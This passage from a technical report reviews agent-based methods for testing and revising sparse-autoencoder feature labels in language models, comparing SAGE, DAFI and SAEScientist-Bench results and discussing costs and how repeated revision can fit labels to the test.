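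| Ablation | Zero at every token, reconstruction error kept; drop of 0.02, controls 0.00 to 0.05 |
| Steering | Edits of 10%, 20% and 40% of the average activation length; forecasts in 2% of continuations, controls 1% to 3% |
| Not tested | Other languages, longer texts |

The record should include the prompt used to generate the texts, because it determines how hard the test is. The prompt in *SAEExplainer* specifies natural sentences of 15 to 30 words with varied contexts, subjects and phrasings, which is a good start. But it also specifies sentences that match the label unambiguously and activate the feature strongly, so it will produce few borderline cases, and the tester has to request those separately.

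### Agents that test and revise labels

Several groups have built agents to automate this cycle. In SAGE (November 2025), Han and colleagues use GPT-5 to write four candidate labels from the ten excerpts that activate a feature most strongly. For each label, GPT-5 writes a test text and reads the feature's activation on it. It then accepts the label, refines it, rejects it after repeated failures, or keeps it and tries another text to find out why the prediction failed. If several unrelated labels remain, the final description lists them all.

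Neuronpedia's label for one feature in a Qwen model described negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the label to "can't".

Han and colleagues compared SAGE's labels with Neuronpedia's on ten features in each of 12 layers, four layers from each of three models. They measured the share of sentences written from the label that activated the feature to at least half its highest activation in the ten excerpts. Averaged over the layers, this share was 0.30 for Neuronpedia's labels and 0.59 for SAGE's. They also computed a simulation score like that of Bills and colleagues, which was 0.64 for Neuronpedia's labels and 0.71 for SAGE's. The gain in simulation score is more informative, because the first measure favors narrow labels and closely resembles the test SAGE uses to revise its labels.

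In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (May 2026), Marin-Llobet and Ferrando added an agent that finds features to explain. A user supplies groups of prompts, such as texts in different languages, and the agent looks for features that fire more in one group than in the others. When they tested it on the neurons of a small model whose weights are mostly zero, it found two of the four neurons that other researchers had identified by hand as responsible for closing quotation marks.

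One explaining agent tests each label on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 that should not, ranks the labels by seven scores, and revises them up to four times. If two labels with different meanings do about equally well, it flags the feature as having several meanings. For example, it flagged a feature for which "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" both scored well.

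Each model's refined labels were compared with an original label that the same model wrote in one attempt. A refined label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. This is weak evidence for the consistent improvement that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe, because each original label was ranked against up to four refined ones. If all five labels were equally good, a refined one would rank first 80% of the time. The Gemini and Claude results are therefore close to chance, and with GPT-4o mini the original label ranked first more often than any single refined one. A fairer test would compare only the final label with the original, on new texts.

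### Separate labels for inputs and outputs

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes DAFI, an agent from September that writes three hypotheses for each feature, covering what activates it, what it promotes, and how the two are related. DAFI scores the hypotheses separately, so it can revise one without changing the others.

The input score is the harmonic mean of two shares, the matching texts that activate the feature and the near misses that don't. The output score starts from the tokens whose logits change most when DAFI amplifies the feature:

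output score = (increases the label covers − decreases the label covers) / (all increases)

Suppose amplification raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "table" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1. The label "affectionate words" covers "cute" and "lovely", so it scores (3 + 2)/6, or 0.83. "Words for describing animals" also covers "fierce", so it scores (3 + 2 − 1)/6, or 0.67. For the third hypothesis, a judge model rates the proposed relation from 1 to 5.

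Liu and colleagues compared DAFI with SAGE on inputs and with TokenChange, a method from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, on outputs, using 100 features from Gemma 2 2B. They also tested Claude Code, a general coding agent, on the task with 25 features.

| Method | Input score | Output score | Tokens used per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 78.3% | – | 796,000 |
| TokenChange | – | 27.8% | 4,840 |
| Claude Code, no budget limit | 94.0% | 54.8% | 13.3 million |
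| DAFI | 91.4% | 66.7% | 758,000 |

DAFI's advantage over SAGE comes mostly from near misses. Features stayed inactive on 91% of the near misses written for DAFI's labels and 73% of those written for SAGE's. DAFI's 39-point gain over TokenChange in output score is harder to interpret. DAFI revises its labels for up to ten rounds to raise this score and reports the best round, whereas TokenChange writes its label in one pass. In a larger run with 250 features, DAFI's first drafts had an output score of 32.5%, not far above TokenChange's. Most of the gap therefore comes from revision, which may have improved the labels, fitted them to the test, or both.

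One of DAFI's repairs can also raise a score without making the label more accurate. When a feature fires on near misses, DAFI may add exclusions to the label. This helps if the label was unclear about whether those texts counted. But if the feature really does fire on them, the label should include them. Excluding other texts, on which the feature doesn't fire anyway, could raise the score by making the next batch of near misses easier.

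Separate hypotheses for a feature's inputs and outputs are still useful. Liu and colleagues judged that the input and output labels had different meanings for 70.7% of the 215 features where both labels passed. One feature fires on text about tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Another fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst", which seem unrelated. The percentage depends on how strictly "different" is defined, since "tourism" and "tourist destinations" could count as the same subject. Two researchers independently classified 40 features and agreed on 70% of them.

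### Finding a feature for a given concept

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) reverses the task. An agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text or job postings, and has to find the feature that best represents it among 131,072 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The agent can write its own texts and measure any feature on them, but it can't see the reserved texts used to score it. Each agent attempted each of the 20 tasks three times.

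Each submitted feature gets three scores:

- Rank compares how prominent the feature is on matching texts, among all features in the layer, with a reference feature that scores 100. Most reference features came from the researchers' own search, and some from Neuronpedia.
- Activation measures how well the feature separates eight matching texts from eight near misses and four unrelated texts. Perfect separation scores 100 and chance scores 0.
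- Steering measures how much amplifying the feature increases the concept in answers to 20 instructions. GPT-4o rates the steered answer, the ordinary answer and one steered in a random direction, in shuffled order, without knowing which is which.

| | Overall | Rank | Activation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference features | 85.6 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 (best overall) | 65.8 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
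| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Grok 4.6 (best at steering) | 62.9 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (lowest of ten) | 50.3 | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 |

The agents scored nearly as high as the reference features on activation, but little more than half as high on steering. The activation gap may be smaller than it looks, because Tan and colleagues had already checked reference features on the reserved texts. Steering scores also don't fall when outputs are broken, so one real estate feature scored 94 even though 52.5% of its outputs were broken.

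Twelve non-matching texts are also too few to define a concept's limits. The reference feature for Portuguese separated the reserved texts perfectly, but when GPT-5.6 Sol tested it on new texts, the feature activated more strongly on an English passage about the Portuguese language (33.7) than on either of two passages in Portuguese.

Some agents designed good tests but misread the results. Claude Opus 5 rejected a supposed cat feature because it fired more strongly on "Copycat killer" than on a sentence about a cat. But in one of its Portuguese runs, the model submitted a feature that activated at 3.8 on a Portuguese sentence and 4.5 on the English translation. GLM-5.2 submitted a feature for clinical symptoms that fired strongly on a patient history with no symptoms, and dismissed this result as negligible.

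### Why a revised label needs fresh texts and another judge

An agent that keeps revising a label will eventually get a good score by luck. Suppose it tests each version on five matching texts and five near misses, and accepts the label if the feature behaves as predicted on at least four of each. If the label is right about only 70% of texts of each kind, it passes a single round 28% of the time. Even if the revisions never improve it, the chance of passing at least once is 63% within three rounds and 96% within ten.

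DAFI requires a score of 80% on both kinds of text, but lowering the requirement to 70% doesn't change how many features pass. This may be because each score came from about five texts; with exactly five, no score can fall between 60% and 80%. Runs took 2.9 rounds on average.

The remedy is to set aside a final batch of texts that neither the agent nor the tester uses while revising the label. The batch needs to be large enough to apply the pass marks, and any further revision requires a new batch.

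Testing a label on new texts won't reveal an error about the concept if the same model repeats that error at every step. This is a risk for SAGE, which uses GPT-5 in every role, and for the search for counterexamples to reasoning features that uses Gemini. For at least a sample of the texts, a person or a different model should therefore judge whether the concept is present.

Liu and colleagues checked their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which also writes DAFI's labels. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 87% of the judge's pass decisions on outputs and 80% on the relation between inputs and outputs. Two of the researchers, who hadn't seen the scores, agreed with 95% and 92.5% of the judge's decisions on the relation for 40 features. This is good evidence that the judge wasn't unusually lenient. But GPT-5.6 Sol received the same evidence as the judge, so its agreement doesn't show that the labels hold for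 new texts.

### Testing one feature or screening a dictionary

The cost of these tests matters mainly when they are run on a whole dictionary. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured about $0.0002 and 7 seconds for a one-attempt label with GPT-4o mini, and $0.006 and 3 minutes for their agent. For 131,072 features, that would be about $25 for one-attempt labels or $800 for the agent. With the stronger GPT-5.4, they project $0.12 per feature, or about $16,000 for the dictionary. The real cost may be closer to $50,000, because their projection for GPT-4o mini was a third of what they measured. DAFI would need about 100 billion tokens for a dictionary of that size.

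Human checking takes far more time. In the invented weather example, a person would have to read about 500 texts, not counting the edited sentences. At 20 seconds each, that takes nearly three hours, and doing the same for every feature in the dictionary would take one person about 180 years.

One pass over a corpus gives the activations of every feature, so features can share some of the computation. Liu and colleagues compared this with a targeted search that runs nearly every token in the model's vocabulary as a very short text. For one feature, the search processed 87% fewer tokens than the corpus pass. For 100 features, it processed 86% more, because some features needed their own searches. A targeted search can also find rare triggers. One feature didn't fire on any token by itself, but it fired on 39 tokens when they followed the word "Despite", including "soundness" and "flawless".

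It makes sense to screen a whole dictionary with a quick test such as detection, preferably with near misses, and to save the full set of tests for features that someone intends to rely on. To estimate how reliable the dictionary's labels are overall, a tester can run the full set on a random sample of features. A sample of 100 would take about seven weeks of reading and would estimate the share of good labels to within about ten percentage points.
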